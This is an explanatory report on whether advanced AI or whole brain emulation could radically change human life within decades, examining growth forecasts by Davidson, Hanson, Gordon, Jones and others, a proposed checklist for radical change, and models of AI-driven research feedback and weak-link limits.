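# Would advanced AI or brain emulation make human life radically different within decades, and how far can such predictions be trusted?

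## What is being predicted, and what would count as a radically different life?

Some economists and AI researchers expect machines to take over most human work within a few decades, and expect human life to change more as a result than it did during industrialisation. Others expect economic growth and daily life to stay close to their long-term trends. The predictions of radical change rest on two technologies. Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that can do most of the work people do, at similar or lower cost. Whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nearly all claims about either technology are long-range forecasts (ten or more years ahead).

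### Who predicts what, and by when

Much of the recent debate about AI goes back to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation (now Coefficient Giving) that was deciding in 2016 how much attention to give AI risks. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used the term "transformative AI" for AI that sets off a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The organisation put the chance of such AI by 2036 at 10% or more. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, later explained that most readers thought the term meant a smaller change than intended, because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller.

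Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, turned the idea into the question of whether the world economy could grow ten times faster than it does now. Davidson argued that this would require AI to replace workers in most jobs, including scientific research, starting businesses and running factories. Davidson gave this growth at least a 10% chance by 2100, and gave at least a 25% chance to slow growth, with the world economy taking about 50 years to double. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put the odds of explosive growth by the end of the century at roughly even, but warned against confidence in that figure because it applies economic models outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, considered machines that can perform every task a human can, with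 robots for the physical ones. Jones thinks faster growth is quite possible but expects "weak links", the tasks that production needs but machines cannot yet do, to delay the large gains.

The economic case for emulation comes mostly from the economist Robin Hanson. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he supposed that engineers might learn to copy a brain before they learned to write human-level intelligence from scratch. Similarly, programmers who move software to a new machine need to understand the language it is written in, but not why the program works. To copy a brain, engineers would scan it in fine detail, model how each small unit turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run all the modeled units together on a computer.

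*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes behind them. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and adds that an emulation must, at minimum, include nearly all of the brain's neurons and connect them according to an accurate map of the brain's wiring.

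Emulation would matter economically because an emulated person, whom Hanson calls an "em", could be copied. A copy of a trained em could start work immediately, without a childhood or schooling, so the workforce could grow as fast as factories could build computers. In Hanson's scenario, ems replace humans in almost all jobs, and most humans live in retirement on the returns from an economy run by ems.

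Hanson's dates are rough. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he compared how many times the industrial economy has doubled with how many times animal brains doubled in size before humans appeared, and arrived at a transition around 2075. His *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) puts it "sometime in the next century". Sandberg and Bostrom thought human emulation possible before mid-century if models of the electrical behaviour of neurons turn out to be detailed enough, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts it a few decades away.

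In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with Horgan, Hanson described the age of ems as one scenario among many, worth a book because its probability is at least 1%. The IEEE Spectrum article opens more boldly, with "I expect". On the blog Overcoming Bias, he called that wording a bit too bold and said the last draft sent to the magazine had "may".

### Growth rates and doubling times

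Most of these forecasts are given as growth rates, and small differences in yearly rates lead to large differences in size over a generation. The doubling time, or how long something takes to double in size, is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) at a constant yearly growth rate g. At low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer, so something that grows 2.5% a year doubles in about 28 years.

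| Constant growth | Doubling time | Size after 1 year | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35 years | 1.02 times | 1.6 times |
| 2.5% a year | 28 years | 1.025 times | 1.9 times |
| 3.5% a year | 20 years | 1.035 times | 2.4 times |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 1.3 times | about 700 times |
| Doubling every month | 1 month | 4,096 times | 2 to the power of 300 |

Jones puts US growth over the past 150 years at roughly 2% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a survey in which economists' median forecast for US growth was 2.5%, or 3.5% assuming very rapid AI progress. At either forecast rate, the economy would roughly double in a generation, which is a familiar pace.

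Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of 30% a year in world output. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out that even poor countries catching up with rich ones have never grown so fast. Erdil and Besiroglu add the requirement that output exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. If a catastrophe cut world output from 100 to 50 and it then rebounded to 70 in a year, that 40% growth would not count under their definition.

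Davidson illustrates the rate with familiar events. Electrification in Britain and the United States ran from about 1880 to 1950. At ten times the pace, it would have taken seven years. The first commercial mobile phone cost about $10,000 in 1983, and by 2021 some 3.5 billion people used smartphones. That change would have taken four years.

In Hanson's scenario, the economy doubles every month, which would make it 4,096 times larger after a year. After 25 years it would have grown by a factor with 91 digits, so growth this fast could only last a short time. Hanson accepts that land and raw materials on Earth would eventually run out.

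Hanson extrapolates this rate from past growth. He estimates that the hunter-gatherer population doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 and the industrial economy every 15, so growth sped up roughly 250-fold and then 60-fold. He concludes that a third speed-up would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months, so even if the pattern holds, it supports a slower range than Hanson's.

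### Why output can mislead about daily life

An economy can grow quickly without much change in how people live. World output equals the number of people multiplied by their average income, as Davidson notes, so it can double because the population doubles, without anyone getting richer. This could matter in practice with ems. If a billion of them worked for just enough to cover their running costs, measured output would leap, but a retired human's daily life might stay much the same.

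Output growth can also understate gains in welfare. England's output per head rose by 32% between 1800 and 1850, while the economic historians Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong, whose results the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) reports, put the rise in welfare at 39%. Gallardo-Albarrán, writing for the LSE (2022), explains that a broader measure is needed because better material standards in industrialising countries did not always bring better health or shorter working time, so income alone can overstate or understate welfare. Output also leaves out unpaid work at home, so a machine that did all of a family's cooking and cleaning would appear in the statistics mainly as its purchase price.

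### A checklist for daily life

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found all four definitions of transformative AI it examined somewhat ambiguous, and asked what would count as "radical changes" to society, welfare, wealth or power. One way to answer is to consider different kinds of change separately. Muehlhauser did this for the past in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, using life expectancy, income per head, extreme poverty, energy use, military capacity and democracy. He found no usable long-run data on happiness or social life, which are needed to judge how much daily life has changed.

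The checklist below covers seven parts of life. No agreed standard exists, so its thresholds are a proposal, and readers can substitute stricter or looser ones. The thresholds apply to the typical person in a large country over 25 years. The time-use figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), in which about 6,100 Americans each reported how they spent one day.

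| Part of life | Starting point | Proposed threshold, within 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 3.0 hours of paid work a day, averaged over all Americans aged 15 and over | 1.5 hours or less, or most working hours in kinds of job that barely existed at the start |
| Income | Today's median income, after inflation | Four times as much |
| Length and health of life | A long-run gain of about 2.5 years of life expectancy per decade | 15 more years, most of them healthy |
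| Home | About 2 hours of household activities a day in the US | 1 hour or less |
| Learning | Human teachers, and schooling largely as preparation for a job | Most pupils learn mainly from machines, or most people no longer study in order to earn a living |
| Company | 35 minutes a day of socialising in the US | Most adults converse more with machines or ems than with other humans |
| Who makes up society | Human beings | Ems or AI systems hold political rights, or outnumber humans as workers |

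A country that passed one or two of these would have changed a great deal in some areas of life. If it passed four or more, it seems fair to call life there "radically different".

The figure of 3.0 hours of work looks low because the average includes weekends, students and retired people. Full-time employees who work on a weekday work 8.5 hours. To reach the income threshold, the median person's income would have to grow by about 5.7% a year, so growth of 2.5% or 3.5% would not be enough. With explosive growth, it would reach the threshold in a little over five years if the median person received a proportionate share.

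An existing threshold for radical gains in length of life is too low for this report. According to the Lifespan Research Institute, Olshansky and colleagues define "radical life extension" as a gain of about 0.3 years of life expectancy per calendar year, or 7.5 years in 25. Yet the demographer James Vaupel, quoted in *In Methuselah's Mould*, put the ordinary pace since 1840 at 2.5 years a decade, or a little over six years in 25. Gains have slowed since 1990 in the countries Olshansky and colleagues studied, so a return to 0.3 would be important. It would still be close to what several generations have already lived through, which is why the checklist sets the bar at twice that pace.

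Changes in the company people keep are harder to measure. Americans spent 41 minutes a day socialising in 2015 and 35 in 2025, a noticeable decline but far from a radical one. Screen time would be a poor substitute because people already watch television for an average of 2.6 hours a day. The threshold therefore concerns conversation, although published time-use figures do not separate talking with people from talking with machines.

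The last row matters most if emulation succeeds. Hanson observed in 1994 that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification once one person could become a large family of copies. A society would have to decide whether a thousand copies of one lawyer get a thousand votes, and that decision could change human lives a good deal, whatever happened to incomes.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about advanced AI and brain emulation tend to conflate three questions: whether and when the technology will arrive, how it would affect the economy, and how it would affect daily life.

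Davidson gets his figure of 10% by multiplying a more than 30% chance that human-level AI arrives early enough in the century by a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows if it does. A critic who rejects the result should be able to say which estimate is wrong. They might dispute the first because they doubt that AI can run a laboratory, or the second because they think the need for power stations and planning permission would hold back growth anyway.

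Neither number measures change in daily life, and a third multiplication would not be enough to include it, because daily life could pass several of the thresholds without explosive growth. Machines might halve housework, or become most people's usual company, in an economy growing at 3%. An estimate of the chance of a radically different life therefore has to include futures both with and without explosive growth. As an invented example, if explosive growth has a 10% chance of happening, and life has an 80% chance of changing radically with it and a 20% chance without it, the total chance of radical change is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20, or 26%. More than two-thirds of that comes from futures without explosive growth, so even a conclusive argument against explosive growth would lower the total only to 20%.

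Separating the questions also helps show where experts disagree. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the source of the 2.5% and 3.5% forecasts, found that experts differ mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy and much less over how fast AI will improve. Even rapid progress in AI may therefore leave much of their dispute unresolved.

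## How much has daily life changed within a few decades before?

American families in 1870 had no electric light, and most carried water into the house by hand. In *Off Its Pinnacle*, a summary of his book on American living standards, Gordon (2016) calls the next hundred years a "special century" and argues that no other period has changed ordinary life so much. He attributes the change to a cluster of late nineteenth-century inventions, chiefly electricity and the internal combustion engine. These inventions took a long time to reach ordinary homes. Advisor Perspectives' *Robert Gordon, the Special Century and the Prospects for Economic Growth* (2015) divides the century into a period of invention up to 1940 and a period of mass distribution up to 1970, so those two years are useful points for comparison.

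### American life since 1870

In the table below, the 1870 life expectancy and the infant deaths up to 1970 come from the economic historian Michael Haines. The later life expectancies are official figures from the National Vital Statistics Report (2002), the CDC and, for 2024, *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026). The income row extends Jones's long-run trend of 2% growth a year. The other rows are rounded figures from the census and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and those for 1870 are rough.

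| United States | 1870 | 1940 | 1970 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 45 (whites only) | 62.9 | 70.9 | 79.0 |
| Deaths before age one, per 1,000 births | 176 (whites only) | 43 white, 74 Black | 18 white, 31 Black | 5.5 |
| Weekly hours in manufacturing | about 60 | about 38 | about 40 | about 40 |
| Women in paid work | about 1 in 7 | about 1 in 4 | 43% | about 57% |
| Homes with electric light | none | 79% | nearly all | nearly all |
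| Homes with hot and cold piped water, a bath or shower, and a flush toilet | very few | 55% | 93% | over 99% |
| Adults over 25 who finished high school | very few | 24% | 55% | about 91% |
| Income per person on a 2% trend (1870 = 1) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 21 |

The 1870 figures for child deaths are the least certain numbers here. Few states registered births and deaths, so Haines estimated infant deaths from the death rates of people aged 5 to 20. McDevitt-Irwin and Irwin (2025), in *Infant mortality among US whites in the 19th century*, instead used the ratio of boys to girls under five in the census. Baby boys die more often than baby girls, so high infant mortality lowers the share of boys among surviving children. They estimate 60 to 110 deaths per 1,000 white births between 1850 and 1880, with a rise by 1900. If the true figure for 1870 was 85, and Haines's death rates at later ages are right,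 life expectancy was about 50 instead of 45, which would reduce the gain over the special century by roughly a fifth.

Time spent on housework fell less than the spread of appliances suggests. The economist Valerie Ramey combined time-use surveys from across the twentieth century and found in 2009 that women of prime working age spent only about six fewer hours a week on housework in 1965 than in 1900. Their weekly hours fell by another 12 by 2005, while men's rose by 13 over the century. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners made the work much lighter, but families came to expect cleaner clothes and homes, and fewer had servants.

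These changes came at different times, which matters for predictions about the next few decades. Factory hours fell by a third between 1870 and 1940 and then stopped falling, although Keynes had forecast in 1930 that they would keep falling. By 1940, about four-fifths of homes had electric light, but only a little over half had full plumbing. Most of the rest got plumbing by 1970. Women's paid work grew most after 1940.

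No 25-year stretch of this history would count as "radically different" on the checklist in the previous section, which requires four changes out of seven. Three of the seven concern machines as teachers, companions or members of society, so a historical period would have to meet all of the other four, including a fourfold rise in median income. Gordon puts growth in output per person at 2.11% a year between 1920 and 2014. At that rate, income grows 1.7-fold in 25 years and takes 66 years to quadruple. Health came closest to meeting its threshold, a gain of 15 years in life expectancy. Haines's figures show life expectancy among Black Americans rising from 48.5 in 1930 to 60.7 in 1950, and five more years at that pace would have been enough. Radical change within a generation would therefore have to be much faster than the change during the special century.

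### Has change slowed since 1970?

Output per hour of work grew 2.82% a year from 1920 to 1970, over a percentage point faster than in the three decades before or the four decades after. Better schooling and additional machinery contributed about the same amount to growth in all three periods, so Gordon credits the difference to innovation. He argues that since 1970 innovation has mostly improved entertainment, communication and the handling of information, while food, clothing, housing, transport and health have improved more slowly.

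Gains in life expectancy have also slowed. White Americans gained about 2.8 years per decade between 1870 and 1940 and 2.2 between 1940 and 1970. Since then, the population as a whole has gained 1.5 per decade. According to CBS News' *Life expectancy in U.S. hit record high of 79 years in 2024*, it was already close to 79 in 2014, before it stalled and then fell in the pandemic. But Scientific American reports that most other developed countries had reached the low to mid-80s by 2024, so some of the slowdown reflects American health problems rather than a shortage of medical inventions.

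Factors other than technology lower Gordon's forecast for 2015 to 2040. He expects output per hour to grow 1.2% a year, close to the average since 1970 outside the internet boom. He then subtracts for retiring workers, rising inequality and the cost of public debt, which leaves the median person's disposable income growing 0.3% a year, or about 8% over the 25 years.

The main reply is that GDP leaves out much of the value of digital technology. Search engines and online maps are free to use, so they count toward GDP mainly through advertising. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) tried to measure the missing value by asking Americans how much money they would accept to give up various services for a year. The median answer was about $17,500 for search engines, $8,400 for email and $3,600 for digital maps. If those answers are even roughly right, people's lives have improved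 far more since 1990 than their incomes suggest.

Gordon agrees that GDP misses a great deal, but argues that it missed even more before 1970, when it left out most of the value of running water, indoor bathrooms and children who survived. The same survey question would produce enormous sums for those too, since few people would give up piped water for a year at any price they were likely to be offered. Chad Syverson (2017) estimated that the slowdown in American productivity after 2004 had reduced annual output by about $2.7 trillion by 2015, far more than existing estimates of the value of free digital services. The slowdown also appeared in dozens of countries, and was no worse in those that used more digital technology.

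This makes it hard to dismiss the slowdown as a measurement error, although some of Gordon's examples are now outdated. He described retail as nearly static in 2016, when e-commerce made up about 6% of sales. The Census Bureau put that share at about 16% in 2024.

Jones finds hardly any change of pace over the same century. Income per person stayed on its 2% trend through electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. This is easier to reconcile with Gordon's account than it seems, because Gordon measures productivity per hour and Jones measures income per person. Shorter working weeks held back income per person early in the period, and women's move into paid work supported it after 1970. Jones also suggests that growth might have slowed without the great inventions, and that each one only kept the trend going. If so, a very important new technology could arrive without changing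 the growth rate.

### Countries that changed faster

South Korea went through many of the changes of the special century in about a third of the time. Its income per person grew 7.1% a year from 1965 to 1990, according to the World Bank, enough to multiply income more than fivefold and pass the checklist's income threshold. Farming employed over three-fifths of Korean workers in the early 1960s and under a fifth in 1990. Life expectancy rose from the mid-fifties in 1960 to about 71 in 1990, just short of the pace the checklist requires. China began later, and its total output has grown by an average of over 9% a year since 1978, according to the World Bank.

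Both countries could grow this fast because richer countries had already invented most of what they needed. A Korean steelmaker in 1970 could buy a working design for a blast furnace, hire people who knew how to run one and sell the steel in existing markets. Vaccines and sewers had decades of evidence behind them. Moving workers from small farms to factories also raised output at once, but a country can only do that until its farms run short of workers. A country also has less to copy as it catches up with the richest ones, and South Korean growth has since dropped to a few percent a year or less.

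The most technologically advanced countries have to invent new technology before they can use it, and none of them has sustained 7% annual growth in income per person for a generation. Advanced AI would have to be the first thing to raise their growth that high, since no richer country has already built an economy around AI for others to copy. South Korea shows that families, schools and firms can adapt when incomes rise fivefold within 25 years. If growth in the most advanced countries stays near 2% a year, the reason is probably not that people cannot cope with faster change.

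### Foraging, farming and industry

The argument for much faster growth draws on all of human history, of which a century and a half is a small part. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled world output over two million years. Coefficient Giving credits him as the first to do this for output instead of population.

Hanson proposes that several economies grow side by side, each at its own steady rate. A new way of producing things starts tiny but grows faster than the rest until it makes up most of the total, at which point the whole world economy grows at its rate. The simplest version adds the economies together and needs four of them to fit the data, including one that doubles every 58 years and that Hanson finds hard to interpret. His preferred version needs only three. It combines an old economy x and a new one y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where a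 high value of a makes the new economy take over suddenly and a value near zero makes the change very gradual.

| Era | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred formula |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unexplained, largest from 1730 | 58 years | (not needed) |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | about 3 weeks to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

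The figures in the last row are 6.3 years divided by three ratios between the growth rates of successive eras. In the preferred version, farming grew about 246 times as fast as foraging, and industry will eventually grow about 144 times as fast as farming. Hanson adds a third ratio by treating the evolution of larger animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, as an era before foraging. Foraging grew about 152 times as fast as brain size. The results are 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks, respectively.

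The three answers look consistent, but they depend on the formula. The simple sum fits the data almost as well as Hanson's preferred formula, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. In its slowest extrapolation, output doubles every four years, or grows about 19% a year, which would be extraordinary but below the usual threshold for explosive growth. Hanson also tested both formulas using only data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred formula predicted 22-fold.

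Hanson's preferred formula has the world economy slowly approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years, with the industrial economy overtaking the older one in 2020. Total growth at that point should be the average of the two rates, or about 5.7% a year, but world output has grown by roughly 3% to 4% a year this century. Hanson considered the timing less reliable than the growth rates, and his various assumptions put the next transition anywhere from 1963 to 2162.

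The early data are very poor. Only two of Hanson's 54 data points cover the time before 10,000 BC. One, about 10,000 people two million years ago, is inferred from genetic evidence. The other, half a million people around 750,000 BC, comes from a separate 1984 estimate. After that, the series converts population into output, using population figures mainly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls most of the atlas's figures before 1500 little more than guesses. For Burma, the atlas cites a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, but gives populations back to 400 BC.

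Guinnane also found that McEvedy and Jones believed population had grown at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages, and chose some of their numbers to fit. The steady growth that Hanson found in the farming era may therefore partly reflect their assumption. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later blog post, Hanson also calls the data on foraging and early farming "pretty poor". He looks for support in archaeological evidence that stone-tipped spears and settled villages developed gradually, as a smooth transition to farming would require.

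Ben Garfinkel reviewed the evidence on growth before 1800 in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and concluded that the Industrial Revolution could just as well have been a one-off. Some readers disagreed, arguing that a single, continuous acceleration is a simpler explanation than separate eras and fits the period since 1500 better. David Roodman, who has modelled the same history, replied to Garfinkel that Hanson never specified a statistical test that could show one account to be better than another. Roodman added that with data this bad, sophisticated mathematics may reveal no more than an argument in words.

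Average growth rates are not very sensitive to errors in the population estimates. Using the round numbers in Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article, the population grew from 10,000 to 4 million over two million years, or one doubling every 231,000 years. If the starting figure were too high or too low by a factor of four, the doubling time would still be between about 190,000 and 300,000 years. Growth clearly became much faster with farming, and faster again with industry. Hanson's prediction also requires these two transitions to be instances of a regular process that will happen again at a similar scale. Two transitions are very few to establish such a process, and better population figures for 5000 BC would not increase that number. In the final version of the paper, from December 2000, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within the next century.

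## Could advanced AI make the economy grow many times faster?

The case for a third speed-up in economic growth, after those that came with farming and industry, depends on explaining how it would happen. The usual explanation starts inside AI companies, where AI already does part of the work of improving AI. If this makes AI good enough to do most jobs, the economy could build new workers as it now builds machines. Many economists who doubt that growth would then take off agree that AI will improve quickly, but they think whatever AI could not speed up would still limit output.

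### The feedback loop in AI research

A better AI system can do more of the research that produces the next one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this feedback loop could compress years of progress into months or less. Its co-authors include academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The paper concentrates on software, meaning the algorithms, data and methods behind an AI system. A company can start using a better program almost immediately, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

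AI could supply a very large research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). In a test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's computers could do the daily work of 20 million researchers. If the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI as capable as an expert would need no more computing power than today's AI.

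More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because people make the easiest discoveries first. The returns to research effort, or r, are the number of times software quality eventually doubles each time research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software quality doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run. If r is exactly 1, the extra researchers just make up for the harder problems, and every doubling of quality takes as long as the one before. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

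The mathematics comes from a standard equation in growth economics:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality and E is research effort. λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β, which means that r, defined as λ/β, is greater than 1.

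Ho and Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three areas of AI research, and Chan and colleagues use their results. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration. But the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, so the data do not rule out a feedback loop that fades.

Chan and colleagues then use the average of the central estimates, where λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, to calculate how fast progress would accelerate. Each doubling of software quality would raise the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling would take 76% as long as the last. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, based on recent gains in training efficiency. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, and by then progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

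This result depends heavily on the two inputs. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of progress by 2.6, which is surprising, since researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. Setting λ to 1, a common choice in growth economics, while keeping r the same lengthens the 17 months to nearly two years. A lower r makes a bigger difference. If r were 1.1 and β were unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about five years and require software to become ten billion times better. Physical limits might well prevent that much improvement, and they are why Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually.

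Taken literally, the equation also implies that software would become infinitely good after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues accept that it must break down before then. Economists have mostly tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year.

They identify four frictions that could slow the loop. The first is diminishing returns, which r already includes. The 17-month estimate assumes that none of the other three gets in the way:

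- **Computing power and data.** Researchers need computers to test their ideas. If tests have to grow in proportion to the largest AI systems, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion. Researchers can sometimes predict the behaviour of large systems from small tests, but nobody knows how far this can go. The supply of internet text is also growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. AI can make its own training data where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, but this is harder in fields such as biology.
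- **Tasks that are hard to automate.** A few jobs that only people can do could hold up the rest. There is little evidence on which jobs these would be.
- **Processes that take time.** A leading company's training run can last three months or more. In the 17-month calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, so it would have to come from much shorter training runs or from improving an existing system.

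Past progress also came while computing power was growing rapidly, so the estimates of r may count gains that depended on larger computers as software progress. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a system's initial training, and including those would raise r.

AI companies report that the loop has already begun, though people remain part of it. According to figures Chan and colleagues collected, AI wrote a few percent of the code Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. OpenAI reports using AI in practically all parts of the company, and Google reports using it in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas.

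The 26% figure is more informative than the 80% figure, because a researcher also has to choose what to build and judge whether it worked. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains have not yet reached the level an intelligence explosion would require, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

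### Why growth could accelerate in the whole economy

Faster AI research would not by itself raise the output of farms, hospitals or building firms. The next step in the argument is that firms can buy more machines with their profits, but an economy cannot add adult workers in the same way. As firms add machines to a workforce of fixed size, there are fewer workers per machine, so each new machine adds less to output.

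AI that could replace workers would remove this limit. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe this as letting capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) "self-replicate". In the models they review, this usually raises growth and lowers workers' share of income.

Erdil and Besiroglu set out the simplest version of the argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. Output is A × K^b, where A is the state of technology and K is the stock of machines, including AI. If twice as many machines produce twice as much, b is 1. New ideas raise A, which increases output further because every factory can use the same idea at once. Since output pays for both machines and research, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger.

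A similar loop may explain why growth sped up before about 1900. More output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop weakened when families in richer countries began to have fewer children.

Growth accelerates in this model if b plus the returns to research is greater than 1. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for returns to research in the US economy, so b must be above 0.68. That estimate is the economy-wide counterpart of r, and it is far below the 1.2 to 1.9 estimated for AI software. Growth from research alone would therefore fade, so acceleration also depends on building more machines. Growth can still accelerate even if some inputs, such as land, cannot be manufactured, as long as they account for less than about a third of production.

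Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that growth could speed up this much without any new ideas. They estimate that enough computing hardware to match a human brain costs about $15,000. An average American worker produces well over $100,000 of output a year, so if an AI system running on that hardware could do the same work, its output would soon pay for several more systems like it. On these assumptions, output would grow by 30% a year or more if the economy invested about 20% of it, which is similar to historical saving rates in Western countries.

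The calculation leaves out some substantial costs. The $15,000 does not cover a robot body, which an AI system would need to lay bricks or lift patients. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that machines lose value at far below 30% a year. If AI hardware and other equipment lost 20% a year, the economy would have to invest about a third of its output to grow at the same rate. This is a high share, but fast-growing Asian countries have reached it.

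They add that automating many tasks within a few years could cause a burst of very fast growth, even if that growth did not last. They consider nine objections to these arguments, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and a preference for goods and services provided by people. They find none of the objections decisive but several credible.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), from the organisation where Erdil and Besiroglu wrote their review, is a more detailed model of the same process. It follows money around a loop with three parts:

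1. Spending on chips and research increases "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
2. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and do each of them more efficiently.
3. AI, people and other machines produce output, and part of it pays for more chips and research.

A user chooses the assumptions, and GATE calculates output, consumption, investment and the share of tasks AI can do in each year. Expanding factories quickly costs extra, and a user can add limits such as a fixed supply of land. Other assumptions favour growth. A single planner directs all investment for the benefit of society, with full foresight in the standard version, and the list of tasks never changes. The model also leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI.

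Its results therefore show how output could respond if enough effective compute automated most tasks, but they provide no evidence that this much compute would automate them.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects the research loop to the rest of the economy. Progress in one field of research helps other fields, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research but automates only 5% of tasks in other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years. A physical economy cannot produce infinite output, so the result means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. Davidson and Korinek also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

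### The weak-link objection

A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times as many transistors as computers had in the early 1970s. Jones points out that its user is not 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti turn this observation into a model of the economy. Output depends on a large number of tasks, combined as follows:

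Y = Z × (∫ α_i × Y_i^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y_i is the amount of task i that people or machines do, α_i is that task's importance, and Z is general productivity. The integral adds up all the tasks. Firms use either people or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, tasks must come in fixed proportions, like the wheels and frames of bicycles. At σ = 1 or above, an unlimited supply of one task is enough to make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ is well below 1, so a shortage of any one task could limit total output.

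Suppose machines could do one task without limit, while all other inputs stayed fixed. With σ below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the term for that task falls to zero as its quantity grows. If the task earned a share s of all income, the terms that remain add up to 1−s of the original sum. Output therefore rises by this factor:

(1−s)^(σ/(σ−1))

| Share of income earned by the unlimited tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
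|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third (all cognitive work) | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so an infinite amount of it would add about 2% to output at σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work makes up one third of the economy, or half of what workers earn. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarizes a later essay by Jones and was written by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay. It gives a gain of 19% from automating half of all inputs, which matches the table at σ = 0.2.

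Gains of this size would be hard to see in annual growth rates. If machines took over half of the economy over 20 years and output doubled as a result, this would add about 3.5 percentage points to growth each year. At σ = 0.3, the same automation would add 1.5 points.

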